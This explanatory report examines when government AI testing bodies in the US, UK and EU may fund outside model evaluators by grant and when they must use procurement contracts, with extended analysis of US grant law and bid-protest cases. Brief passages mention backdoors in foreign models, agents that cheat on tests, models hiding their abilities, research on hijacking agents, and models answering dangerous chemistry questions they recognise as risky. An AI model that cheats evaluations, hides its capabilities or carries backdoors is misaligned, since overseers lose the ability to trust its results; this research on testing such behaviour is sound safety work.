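# When governments may fund AI model evaluation by grant and when they must buy it by contract

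## What government testers pay outsiders for, and the instruments they can use

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It includes the tasks, the software that runs the model on them and the report on the results. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that evaluates the most advanced models, and all three rely on companies, universities and non-profits for part of the work. When they pay for it, they can use a grant, which supports someone else's work for a public purpose, or a procurement contract, which buys something for the government. Legally, the choice depends on what the money is for, not on which is more convenient. That purpose is hard to determine for evaluation work, because one set of test questions can help a government reach a decision and also add to the science of testing.

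### The three testing bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and received a new mandate, centred on national security and foreign models, in June 2025. Its next name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name fits a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* Most of the funding papers and agreements predate the change, so CAISI remains the more convenient name.

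NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors. According to slides from March (NIST, 2026), CAISI chairs a task force on such tests with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

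CAISI has recently moved closer to decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that staff reported informally to a White House office, that the centre had no permanent leader, and that publication of its research had been halted. These changes bear on the choice of instrument because a test whose results stay within the White House is harder to present as a contribution to public knowledge.

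CAISI has little money for its remit. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP estimates the working budget at closer to $15 million because it also counts one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill that cleared the House Science Committee in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal.

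The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to ministers and buys through the department's commercial team. Its mission, according to DSIT's contract notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), is to "minimise the surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which it pursues by evaluating frontier models and researching their risks and possible remedies. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to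 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and is the only regulator of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Office can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations and request access to models, and non-compliance can cost a company up to 3% of its global turnover. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*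 dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August.

The most obvious reason testing bodies use outsiders is that 36 people cannot be expert in nerve agents, malware and mass persuasion all at once. Hiring more experts is slow. IFP notes that the ordinary federal pay scale tops out at about $195,000 in Washington, and the House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may recruit. Outsiders also own resources the government lacks, and NIST lists access to private benchmarks among the benefits of its agreements with evaluators. The pool of specialists is small. SecureBio (2026), which builds biological tests, announced its selection by the AI Office as its second major government contract for such work, after an award from CAISI.

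IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. It sets aside a tenth of staff and overhead costs, roughly $7 million, for outside expertise. IFP combines this spending under "contracting and grants", which is fine for a budget, but the official who signs an agreement has to choose one or the other.

### The parts of an evaluation

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of work, which a government can pay for separately or together. The largest European purchase, the AI Office's tender for technical assistance, combines many of them. It was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each deal with one family of risks, and the sixth is for software that can run tests of AI agents across many benchmarks.

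The work usually starts with threat modelling, which means deciding who might use a model to do harm, what steps they would take, and at which step AI would make a difference. For example, specialists studying how a criminal gang might shut down a water company may conclude that getting into the office network is easy but reaching the pumps from there is hard. They would then test whether a model helps with the second step. Under the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, which guide the evaluations that follow.

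Someone then has to write the tasks. Scale AI, for example, recently developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISI. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask, which are much harder to write.

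A score means little without something to compare it with. The best models answered about 67% of DualChem's questions correctly, but how worrying that is depends on how well people would do. To collect a human baseline, testers recruit people to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, for example by giving each of forty network engineers one day with the water-company exercise. The baseline matters most when measuring "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows, because testers need to know how far novices get without the model. Experts can also provide a baseline for judgement. Scale compared the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was with specialists' ratings and found that they differed significantly.

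Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models and found that they often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. IFP makes a good case that running a test takes judgement too. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to experiment to find out what it can do at its best. They then read through hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved the problem, reached the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Some agents also cheat, and CAISI has published its own research on this problem.

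Reporting turns the results into something an official can act on. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one example. Contractors can also supply the report format, and the European tender includes a reporting template and a reference procedure for assessing risk. Governments should hand over only some of this work. Scale would like to build many more of these tests, but its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government itself has to analyse the report and make the policy decisions.

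All this testing depends on research into whether the tests measure what they should. To study how attackers hijack AI agents, CAISI built an imitation of a Google office suite, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and released its improved testing code. It has also built a system that uses an evolutionary process to search for new attacks, because fixed security tests often make models look more secure than they are. IFP calls the design of tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack an open research problem, and expects that people outside government can do much of the work.

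### Whose purpose the work serves

Governments can use either contracts or grants for both research and testing work. DSIT paid about £64,000 under a services contract for a review of AISI's own risk assessment methods. A university might well have done similar research with a grant, but AISI wanted the review for its own use. Grants can also fund work on tests. A group that writes hundreds of tasks and publishes them for every laboratory to use has added to public knowledge, even if a government tester later downloads them.

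The better question is what the government wants the result for. In the European tender, this is clear. The Commission asked for evaluation tools "private to the Commission" to help it assess risks as an enforcer. Its contractors describe the job in the same way. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, and Technopolis Group, which has the lot on risks to society, says its work will support enforcement of the Act. The purpose of DualChem is less clear. Scale published its findings and sees the test as a tool for the government, but it withholds the data because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score better than they should. Withholding data for that reason protects a public benchmark as much as a government one, so it proves little by itself about whose purpose the work serves.

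Most of the law depends on this difference between a result the government will use in its own decisions and one that adds to public knowledge. Under US law, the choice between a grant and a contract depends on the main purpose of the agreement. UK and EU law draw much the same distinction, based on what the supplier owes and what the authority receives for its money.

### Contract, grant and cooperative agreement

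An example shows how the three instruments differ. Suppose a transport department needs to know whether lorries can still cross a bridge safely. It uses a procurement contract to hire an engineering firm, which must inspect the bridge and deliver a report by the end of March. The department decides what it needs, and the firm is obliged to provide it. If the report is late or poor, the department can refuse to pay or insist that the firm redo the work.

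Now suppose the department wants bridges in general to be safer, and gives a university money to study how steel decks crack with age. This is a grant. The researchers proposed the project, they run it, and they publish their findings for any bridge owner to read, including the department. They must spend the money on the agreed purpose and account for it, but they have not promised that the study will reach a useful conclusion.

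A cooperative agreement has the same public purpose as a grant, but the department takes part in the work. Its engineers might help choose which bridges to study, share their own measurements and approve each stage before the next begins. The term comes from US law, which groups grants and cooperative agreements together as "assistance". UK and EU law have no separate category for it.

Press releases use "award", "partnership" and "funding" too loosely to show what kind of agreement an organisation has, and one organisation can hold several kinds with the same agency. SecureBio, for example, reports an award from CAISI and also appears on NIST's list of research partners. DualChem came out of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which despite its name is not a cooperative agreement. Under a CRADA, the government can contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but no federal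 money goes to the partner. Other instruments include "other transactions", which some US agencies may use outside the ordinary rules for contracts and grants, and prizes, which reward whoever solves a stated problem. Usually, a testing body with money for an outside evaluator must choose between a contract, a grant and, in the US, a cooperative agreement.

If an agency gives a grant for work it should have bought by contract, a rival company that would have bid for the contract may object. A court can strike down the grant if it finds that the agency was really making a purchase, and by then the evaluator may have hired its staff.

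Even when the choice between a grant and a contract is lawful, it affects when the work starts and who directs it. Delay is a serious problem in this field. After the release of two models with much stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, IFP found the federal government largely unprepared, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. A tester who has to run a full competition before anyone writes a question may miss several such releases. Placing an order under an existing arrangement may avoid this. A contract also lets an official specify the tasks and reject bad ones. An official who makes a grant has mostly agreed to let the researchers decide, and will find it awkward to ask them halfway through to drop their study and test a newly released model.

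## Choosing the instrument under US law

A US agency that pays an outside evaluator must choose the instrument under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 (FGCAA), codified in title 31 of the US Code. The Act is short and contains nothing specific to AI or research, so CAISI follows the same rules as agencies that pay for housing or wetlands.

### Why Congress passed the Act

Before the Act, agencies used the words "grant", "contract" and "cooperative agreement" inconsistently. An agency could skip the competition that procurement law requires by calling a purchase a grant, or burden a university with paperwork designed for suppliers by supporting it through a contract. Congress addressed both problems in the purposes set out in section 6301 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). It wanted to "maximize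 competition" for contracts, encourage it for grants, and spare recipients "unnecessary administrative requirements".

Girovasi, in *Assistance and Acquisition*, counts $767 billion in federal grants and cooperative agreements in fiscal 2019 and $589 billion in procurement contracts.

The Senate committee behind the bill wrote in 1977 that an agency need only be able to "reasonably justify its choice", so Congress did not expect agencies to prove each choice correct. The Department of Justice quotes this line in *United States of America v. CMS Contract Management Services, et al*, a petition asking the Supreme Court to overturn an appeals court ruling that a housing programme's cooperative agreements were really purchases. The department therefore had good reason to pick the most permissive passages it could find. Even so, an official would be wise to write down the reason for the choice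 before signing anything.

In the Act's early years, agencies sometimes chose the wrong instrument, according to *Agencies Need Better Guidance for Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, and Cooperative Agreements*, a 1981 report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The report attributed these errors to the agencies' own weak efforts and to vague guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending.

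### The tests

Under section 6303, an agency must use a procurement contract when the principal purpose is "to acquire" property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government".

Sections 6304 and 6305, which cover grants and cooperative agreements, have the same purpose test. The agency's principal purpose must be "to transfer a thing of value" to the recipient for a "public purpose of support or stimulation" authorised by federal law, "instead of acquiring" something for the government. The thing of value is usually money, but the original text also mentioned property and services, so an agency could support an evaluator with computing time. The sections differ only in whether the agency expects "substantial involvement" in the work. It must use a cooperative agreement if it does and a grant if it does not.

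An official can turn these tests into three questions and take them in order:

1. **Who gets the principal benefit?** If the government is mainly getting something for its own use, it needs a contract, and the other questions do not arise.
2. **Does a federal law authorise support for this activity?** If none does, the agency cannot give a grant or a cooperative agreement, however worthy the project.
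3. **Will the agency be substantially involved in the work?** A yes leads to a cooperative agreement and a no to a grant.

The order matters because many officials will be tempted to start with the last question. If they choose a cooperative agreement because they want to work closely with an evaluator, they skip the question of what the government is paying for.

The water-company exercise tests whether a model helps a gang get from the office network to the pumps. Suppose the White House has to decide how to respond to a new model, and CAISI pays a security firm to run the exercise on it and report within six weeks. CAISI is buying a service, so it needs a contract. Now suppose a university proposes to study why exercises like this one give different results when another laboratory repeats them, and plans to publish its findings. CAISI will read the study along with everyone else in the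 field, so funding it looks like support. If CAISI's own engineers will run half the experiments, the right form is a cooperative agreement.

### The freedom to buy and the lack of freedom to give

Under the second part of section 6303, an agency may also use a contract when it "decides in a specific instance" that a contract is appropriate. Sections 6304 and 6305 contain nothing similar. An agency may therefore buy something it could have supported with a grant, but it may not use a grant for something it ought to buy.

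The Senate committee's 1977 report illustrated this freedom with an agency that buys medicines and gives them to non-federal hospitals. The final purpose is to help the hospitals, but buying is the sensible way to get the medicines. CAISI could do much the same with a benchmark by commissioning the questions under a contract, rejecting the bad ones and publishing the rest for every laboratory to use. The words "in a specific instance" suggest that an agency should have a reason for each such contract, so a blanket policy of buying everything would fit them poorly.

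There are good reasons for this asymmetry. Girovasi traces the power to make contracts to the Constitution, which lets the executive branch buy what it needs to do its work. Each grant programme, however, needs its own permission from Congress. Procurement law also has stricter rules on competition, which an agency avoids if it makes a grant when it should have bought, while choosing a contract when it could have made a grant doesn't let it avoid any stricter rules.

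Congress can relax the rule. In 1991 it let the Forest Service use cooperative arrangements to print educational materials "notwithstanding" the FGCAA, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Forest Service presumably needed the exception because printing sounds very much like a purchase. Section 6307 also allows the director of OMB to exempt a transaction or a whole programme from the Act. An official at CAISI controls neither route, and even with an exemption from the FGCAA, a grant would need separate legal authority.

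When a project's purposes really are balanced, a contract is the legally safer choice. It may also be slower, so an official should still consider the project's purpose before defaulting to one.

### Projects with parts of different kinds

Section 6308 allows an agency to use different instruments for different parts of a "jointly financed project", meaning one that draws on more than one federal programme or appropriation.

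Suppose CAISI and the Energy Department share the cost of work on chemical risks. One part is a public study of how to compare chemists with models, and the other is a private assessment of three new models for the federal task force that CAISI chairs. The agencies can fund the study by grant and buy the assessment by contract, even if the same university does both.

Section 6308 applies only where the different instruments "would otherwise be appropriate", so each part of a project has to pass the ordinary tests by itself. An official cannot use the section to move the expensive half of a purchase into a grant. It also does not cover a project that CAISI pays for entirely from one appropriation. Even then, nothing in the Act appears to stop an agency from signing two agreements for two separate pieces of work. But if the private assessment cannot begin until the university has finished the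 study, and CAISI is paying for the study mainly to get the assessment, then the study is one step in a purchase.

### "Principal" and "direct"

Deciding who benefits is the hardest part, because almost every agreement benefits both sides. CAISI benefits from any grant it makes for research on testing, since better methods help its staff test models. The public also benefits from every purchase. When CAISI buys an assessment of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, the purpose is to protect people from those agents. NIST could never make a grant for measurement research if any benefit to the government turned an agreement into a purchase, and it would never have to buy anything if any benefit to the public were enough to make the agreement count as support.

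When the purposes overlap, an official has to decide which is the "principal" one. The lesser purpose can be real without changing the answer. A university can still receive a grant even if its work happens to save CAISI some effort, and a company paid to run tests for CAISI is still a contractor even if it publishes a summary of them.

The word "direct" refers to how the benefit reaches the government. CAISI gets a published study of chemistry tests by downloading it, as Google or a university in Delhi would. A confidential report on one model goes straight to CAISI, and the public benefits only if officials act on it.

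Two tests can help in close cases, although neither comes from the Act. If the agency would still pay even if it could never use the result in its own decisions, it probably wants to support the work. If it would still pay even if nobody outside the government could ever see the result, it is probably buying. When both are true, the project has two strong purposes, and an official could reasonably rely on the freedom to use a contract.

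Section 6303 covers benefits to "the United States Government", not only to the agency that pays. If CAISI commissions a test and passes the results to the White House without using them itself, the government still gets the direct benefit, so CAISI could not defend a grant by pointing out that another part of the government wanted the results. This matters more now that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office.

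An agency's mission also matters. In its 1978 guidance on the Act, which the Department of Justice quotes, OMB told agencies that "agency mission and intent must be the guide". A 1980 GAO interpretation, also in the department's petition, pointed to the law that created the programme. Two agencies might therefore reach different conclusions about similar projects. The National Science Foundation exists largely to support research, so a study of how models fail would usually count as support there. CAISI examines models for the government, so an auditor would look harder at whether it had ordered the same study to help with one of its own assessments. But fitting the agency's mission isn't enough to make a project a purchase, because all agencies make grants to further their missions.

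An agency also cannot settle the question by announcing its intent. In the housing case, the department's funding notice described the principal purpose as support for affordable housing, but the appeals court still found that the department was making a purchase. An official needs facts that support the stated purpose, such as who proposed the work, who will use the result and whether anyone else can get it.

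Whether the work is classified is one of the stronger signs of which instrument to use. *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), rules out grants for classified work and requires a contract. It describes grants as giving the public access to services or knowledge. This rule of thumb will not decide most of CAISI's cases, because CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. But several members of its task force do classified work, and some may want their own tests.

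### What NIST has authority to support

The FGCAA determines which instrument an agency should use for a given relationship, but does not give it authority to hand out money. Girovasi calls it an administrative statute for this reason, and says that an agency also needs a programme law that authorises awards for particular activities and recipients.

In 1981 GAO found that some officials had read the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act as a broad new power to give assistance. The original wording may have encouraged them, because one section "authorized and directed" agencies to use the types of agreement that the Act described. Congress dropped that passage when it reorganised title 31 in 1982, because it duplicated the Act's tests for choosing an instrument. GAO believed that Congress had wanted to tidy up the terminology and had left in place the limits in each programme's own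 law.

NIST's authority to award both grants and contracts comes from title 15 of the US Code. Section 272, part of NIST's basic statute, allows the institute to make contracts, grants and cooperative agreements to further the statute's purposes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI, now section 278h-1, which allows NIST's director to support measurement research and the development of best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. The topics it lists include safety, robustness, resistance to attack, auditing mechanisms and benchmarks. For this work the director may use contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions.

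These provisions comfortably cover a grant to a university working out how to measure whether a model hides its abilities, or to a non-profit building a public benchmark. Neither provision mentions tests of a particular company's model, but a research project can still include them. Benchmark developers have to run a benchmark on real models to show that it works, as Scale did with roughly 30 models for DualChem, and they normally name the models when they publish the research.

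A project to determine whether one company's next model is safe to release is much harder to fit within the grant authority. The law authorises support for research, best practices and standards, and a verdict on one product is none of those, though an official could argue that the project counts as work on safety or auditing. The official would do better to ask why CAISI wants the verdict. If the government needs it, as will usually be the case, the correct instrument is a contract, which both sections of title 15 also allow. The sections' silence about particular models therefore rarely prevents a test and mainly limits the use of grants to pay for one. The sections also do not oblige a company to hand over its model, so an evaluator with either a grant or a contract may still depend on the developer's cooperation.

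Title 15 authorizes NIST to make contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, but the director cannot simply pick whichever is quickest. The FGCAA still governs the choice among the three, because section 278h-1 has no "notwithstanding" clause like the one Congress wrote for the Forest Service.

### What counts as substantial involvement

Once an official has established that a project is support and that a law authorises it, the official must choose between a grant and a cooperative agreement. The choice depends on whether the agency expects "substantial involvement" in the project. Sections 6304 and 6305 do not define that term, so agencies have relied on OMB's 1978 guidance.

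Under that guidance, an agency is likely to be substantially involved if its staff do part of the work jointly with the recipient, or if it must approve one stage before the next can begin, helps to choose key staff, or can redirect the project because of its links with other work. Ordinary supervision does not count, so under a grant an agency can still approve the plan before making the award, visit the site, read progress reports, audit the accounts, and step in to correct a problem that it did not foresee.

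The Energy Department's guide sets much the same threshold for research. According to OSTI, involvement is likely to be substantial when a federal employee is "actively assisting, guiding, coordinating, or participating in the project". Most often this means dividing resources between parts of the project or helping to conduct the research, while "normal oversight and stewardship" do not count as substantial involvement.

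In an evaluation project, a monthly call at which the researchers report their progress is oversight. If CAISI uses the call to decide which threat the team will study next, it is guiding the work. Giving the team access to a government computing cluster is probably not enough by itself to call for a cooperative agreement, but assigning two engineers to run the models and interpret the transcripts would be. If CAISI must approve the threat model before anyone writes a task, it is approving a stage of the work, which points to a cooperative agreement even if its staff never work on the tasks.

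The test is how involved the agency expects to be, so the official has to consider this before making the award. An agency that planned to stand back did not choose the wrong instrument just because it later spent a month helping the researchers repair a faulty experiment. It did choose the wrong one if it knew from the start that its staff would be in the laboratory every week.

No percentage or number of hours separates a grant from a cooperative agreement, and GAO reported in 1981 that agencies were having trouble telling them apart. Confusing the two does less damage than a mistake about purpose. Both are assistance, so the confusion doesn't deprive a supplier of the chance to compete for a contract.

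OMB's current rules for assistance, in Part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, keep the same structure. Section 200.201 requires the agency to decide which type of agreement is appropriate and refers it to the FGCAA (CustomsMobile, 2026). The Part 200 definition of a cooperative agreement repeats both halves of the test. In the version in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's glossary entry *Cooperative Agreement*, the agreement must not be used to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit, and it differs from a grant because the agency is substantially involved.

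In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 grantmaking agencies proposed to replace Part 200. The agencies include the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, according to OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The new rules would ban fixed-amount awards and require senior appointees to judge proposals for themselves instead of deferring to peer reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). OMB's later amendments would also take effect without a new rule from each agency. OMB had hoped to finish by 1 October, but Congress barred it from finalizing the rules through 11 December 2026. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to extend the bar, according to the Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). The December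 deadline matters to officials planning a funding call, because the new rules would change how agencies select and manage awards. However, OMB cannot change the tests in sections 6303 to 6305 by regulation.

### Why close involvement does not excuse a purchase

A cooperative agreement has to pass the same purpose test as a grant, so it is lawful only when the project is support and not a purchase. Within that limit, CAISI could help to choose the threats, approve the tasks and watch the models run without a formal procurement. If the project is a purchase, CAISI's involvement does not make the agreement lawful. *Cooperative agreement*, a page in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives a Defense Department definition of the instrument as "the same kind of relationship as a grant" with substantial involvement added.

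The more closely an agency dictates what the evaluator must produce, the more the award looks like a purchase. The Energy Department's guide warns that "requirements could convert a grant into a contract", and a cooperative agreement carries the same risk.

It helps to distinguish taking part in the work from ordering a product. Suppose CAISI's engineers and a university team spend a year developing a way to detect models that hide their abilities, debating the design, sharing the experiments and publishing the method. CAISI is supporting research, even though it is deeply involved. Now suppose CAISI needs a set of tasks to assess next month's models. It gives a company a list of 200 to build, sets a deadline and keeps the right to reject any it dislikes. CAISI is buying those tasks, even if its engineers work in the company's office every day.

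## Defending the choice against protests and lawsuits in the US

A rival that thinks CAISI should have used a contract instead of a grant or cooperative agreement can challenge the choice at GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. Both will ask whether CAISI was mainly buying something. GAO, which decides disputes over federal contracts as well as auditing for Congress, can only recommend a remedy. The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court that hears claims against the government, and it can order one.

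### Who can object, where and when

A bid protest is a formal challenge to how an agency awards a contract. GAO hears protests under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 (CICA), which generally requires agencies to open their contracts to all responsible suppliers. CICA does not cover assistance, so GAO normally dismisses complaints about who won a grant. It makes an exception when the protester argues that the agency is using a grant or cooperative agreement for something it should buy by contract.

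The rival has to raise this argument before proposals are due. Tactical Solutions International, a small business, lost a competition for a State Department cooperative agreement and then argued that the department had really been buying services. GAO dismissed the protest in June 2020, according to Wiley Rein's *GAO Affirms No Jurisdiction over Post-Award Cooperative Agreement Challenges* (2020). The department had announced the type of agreement in its funding notice, so the company should have objected before the deadline. If CAISI publishes a notice offering cooperative agreements for cyber tests, a security firm that thinks CAISI should be buying those tests must protest before the closing date, rather than apply and protest only if it loses.

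GAO's rules have long given a rival ten days to protest a problem it could not have seen in a solicitation, counted from when it knew or should have known of the problem, with a different period for some losing bidders who are owed a debriefing. If CAISI gave a university a cooperative agreement without advertising it, there would be no closing date, so a testing company would probably have ten days from learning of the award. GAO can amend these periods, so both sides should check the current text in title 4, part 21, of the Code of Federal Regulations.

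CICA gives GAO 100 days to decide a protest, or 65 under an express option, and an automatic stay can hold up the work in the meantime. If GAO notifies an agency of a protest before the award, the agency generally may not award the contract until the protest ends. After an award, the agency must suspend performance if GAO's notice arrives within ten days of the award or five days of the date offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. The agency can override the stay in urgent and compelling circumstances or, after an award, when continuing is in the best interests of the United States. Rivals can challenge an override in court. According to a headline beside PubKGroup's *Non-Profit Awarded Contract Funded With Federal Money*, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has held that they need not meet the usual four-part test for an injunction.

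The stay applies to contracts awarded in a procurement, so an agency that insists it is making a grant may argue that it can proceed. An evaluator would still be unwise to hire staff before GAO rules.

GAO closed 1,676 protests in fiscal 2025 and sustained 14% of those it decided on the merits. Protesters obtain relief more often than that, because many agencies voluntarily correct an award before GAO rules.

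A rival can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, either directly or after losing at GAO. The Tucker Act lets the court hear objections to a solicitation, an award or a breach of the law "in connection with a procurement". Here too, a bidder who sees a flaw in a solicitation generally has to object before bidding closes. The court has no deadline to decide, and suing there does not automatically stay the procurement, so the rival must ask for an injunction or hope that the agency agrees to wait.

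Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can bring a bid protest in the Court of Federal Claims. The full Federal Circuit confirmed this in 2025 in a case brought by Percipient.ai, an AI company that wanted to supply software under another firm's contract. Law360's *The 5 Most Important Bid Protest Decisions of 2025* (2026) lists the case. A company that hopes to sell software to CAISI's chosen evaluator therefore could not challenge the award there, and neither could a researcher who only thinks the grant was a bad idea. GAO will not hear the company's protest either if the evaluator runs the purchase itself. PubKGroup reports that GAO found it had no jurisdiction over a contract that a non-profit had awarded with money from a cooperative agreement.

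### The housing department's agreements

The leading case on these questions is *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency*, the housing case the Federal Circuit decided in 2014. The Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court reprints the decisions of GAO and both courts.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) subsidises the rents of poor families in certain privately owned buildings through contracts with the owners. Administering a contract involves checking that the homes are decent and that the owner is paid the right amount on time. By the 1990s HUD administered about 20,000 of these contracts itself, and state and local public housing agencies administered about 4,200.

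In 1997 HUD announced plans to cut its staff from 10,500 to 7,500. Two years later it opened a competition to hand most of its contracts to one housing agency in each state, with two in California. It told applicants that this was not a formal procurement but would "follow many of those principles". Each winner would earn a basic fee, plus more for good performance.

HUD held another competition in 2011, hoping to pay less, and estimated that the new awards would save over $100 million a year. Housing agencies that lost filed 66 protests covering 42 states. HUD withdrew those awards and promised to revise the process, so GAO dismissed the protests without deciding whether the agreements were contracts.

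When HUD tried again in March 2012, it expressly called the agreements cooperative agreements for the first time and added a rule that it would consider an out-of-state applicant only if no qualified in-state agency applied. HUD expected to pay about $260 million in fees and to pass roughly $9 billion in rent subsidies through the housing agencies to owners.

The agencies that protested this time had won earlier agreements without objecting to their form, but the new rule shut them out of other states. If the agreements were really contracts, HUD would have to justify that rule under CICA's requirement of open competition. A past recipient of CAISI funding may likewise challenge a new funding notice that excludes it.

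GAO sided with the protesters in August 2012. It found that HUD was legally required to pay the owners, had primary responsibility for administering the contracts, and planned to do the work itself wherever no qualified agency applied. HUD was therefore paying others for a service it would otherwise have had to perform. GAO recommended that HUD cancel the notice and seek the services through procurement contracts.

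HUD refused to follow GAO's recommendation. It told GAO that it had never used procurement contracts for these agreements in the programme's 38 years, and that open competition might conflict with the law requiring it to work with public housing agencies. Such refusals are rare, and the protesters counted ten between 1997 and 2012, a period in which GAO sustained 1,099 protests.

The protesters sued, and in April 2013 Judge Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for HUD. Wheeler rejected HUD's main argument, that the housing statutes required it to work through public housing agencies, but found that no law required HUD to administer the contracts itself forever. Federal housing law had aimed since 1937 to help states and local governments provide homes, and HUD could pursue that aim while saving money. Wheeler took HUD's decision to deal only with public housing agencies as evidence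 that it wanted more than cheap administration, since otherwise it would have let companies compete.

In March 2014 the Federal Circuit reversed this ruling and held that the agreements were procurement contracts. It denied a rehearing in August. On 20 April 2015, nearly three years after the protests of May 2012, the Supreme Court declined to review the case (Scalzo, *Supreme Court's Denial of Cert Means Questionable Future for Certain Cooperative Agreements*).

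The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in January 2015 that HUD had kept the housing programme running during the litigation by extending 42 older agreements, 15 of them with the agencies that were suing it. In 11 other jurisdictions, where nobody had protested, HUD kept the awards from 2011. The rent subsidies continued, but the new competition HUD had wanted did not produce awards in most of the country. Such a delay would be a bigger problem for a testing body, because an old agreement may cover tests for models that hardly anyone still uses.

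### The court's reasons and the government's replies

The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, disputed all three of the Federal Circuit's reasons for its decision in the petition and again in the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not mean that it agreed with the Federal Circuit, so these arguments remain useful to an agency defending a grant.

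The court concluded that HUD was buying help with its own job, and it relied heavily on HUD's own words. In its budget request for fiscal 2000, HUD had said that it planned "to procure the services of contract administrators" and free its staff for other duties. HUD had judged proposals by their value to the department, and it later described the housing agencies as support for its field staff.

The Solicitor General replied that the saving in staff time proves little, because federal employees could do almost anything an agency funds a state to do. That reply is fair as a general point.

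But HUD had administered these contracts for decades and wanted others to take over the work. CAISI would be in a similar position if it had tested each new model for hacking ability, lost half its engineers, and then given a company a grant to continue the tests.

The two sides disagreed about whether the task still belonged to HUD. GAO had pointed out that HUD signed the contracts with owners and promised to keep the subsidies flowing if a housing agency failed to pay. The Solicitor General answered that housing agencies were parties to about 15,050 of the renewed contracts, while HUD was a party to only about 400, which it administered directly. On this view, HUD was merely a guarantor. This was probably the government's best factual argument, but the Federal Circuit barely discussed it.

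Assistance must transfer a "thing of value" to the recipient. The Federal Circuit found that the rent money did not count, because the housing agencies had to pass it on to owners and return any surplus and interest. It did not count the fees either, because in its view they only covered the cost of administering the contracts for HUD.

The government's argument was much stronger. Congress's original 1978 wording expressly included money, and Congress stated that its shorter 1982 version did not change the substance. The housing agencies could also spend any fees left over after expenses as they liked. In the petition, the Solicitor General compared the rent money to a $1 million donation that a charity must spend entirely on scholarships, which is plainly still something valuable to the charity.

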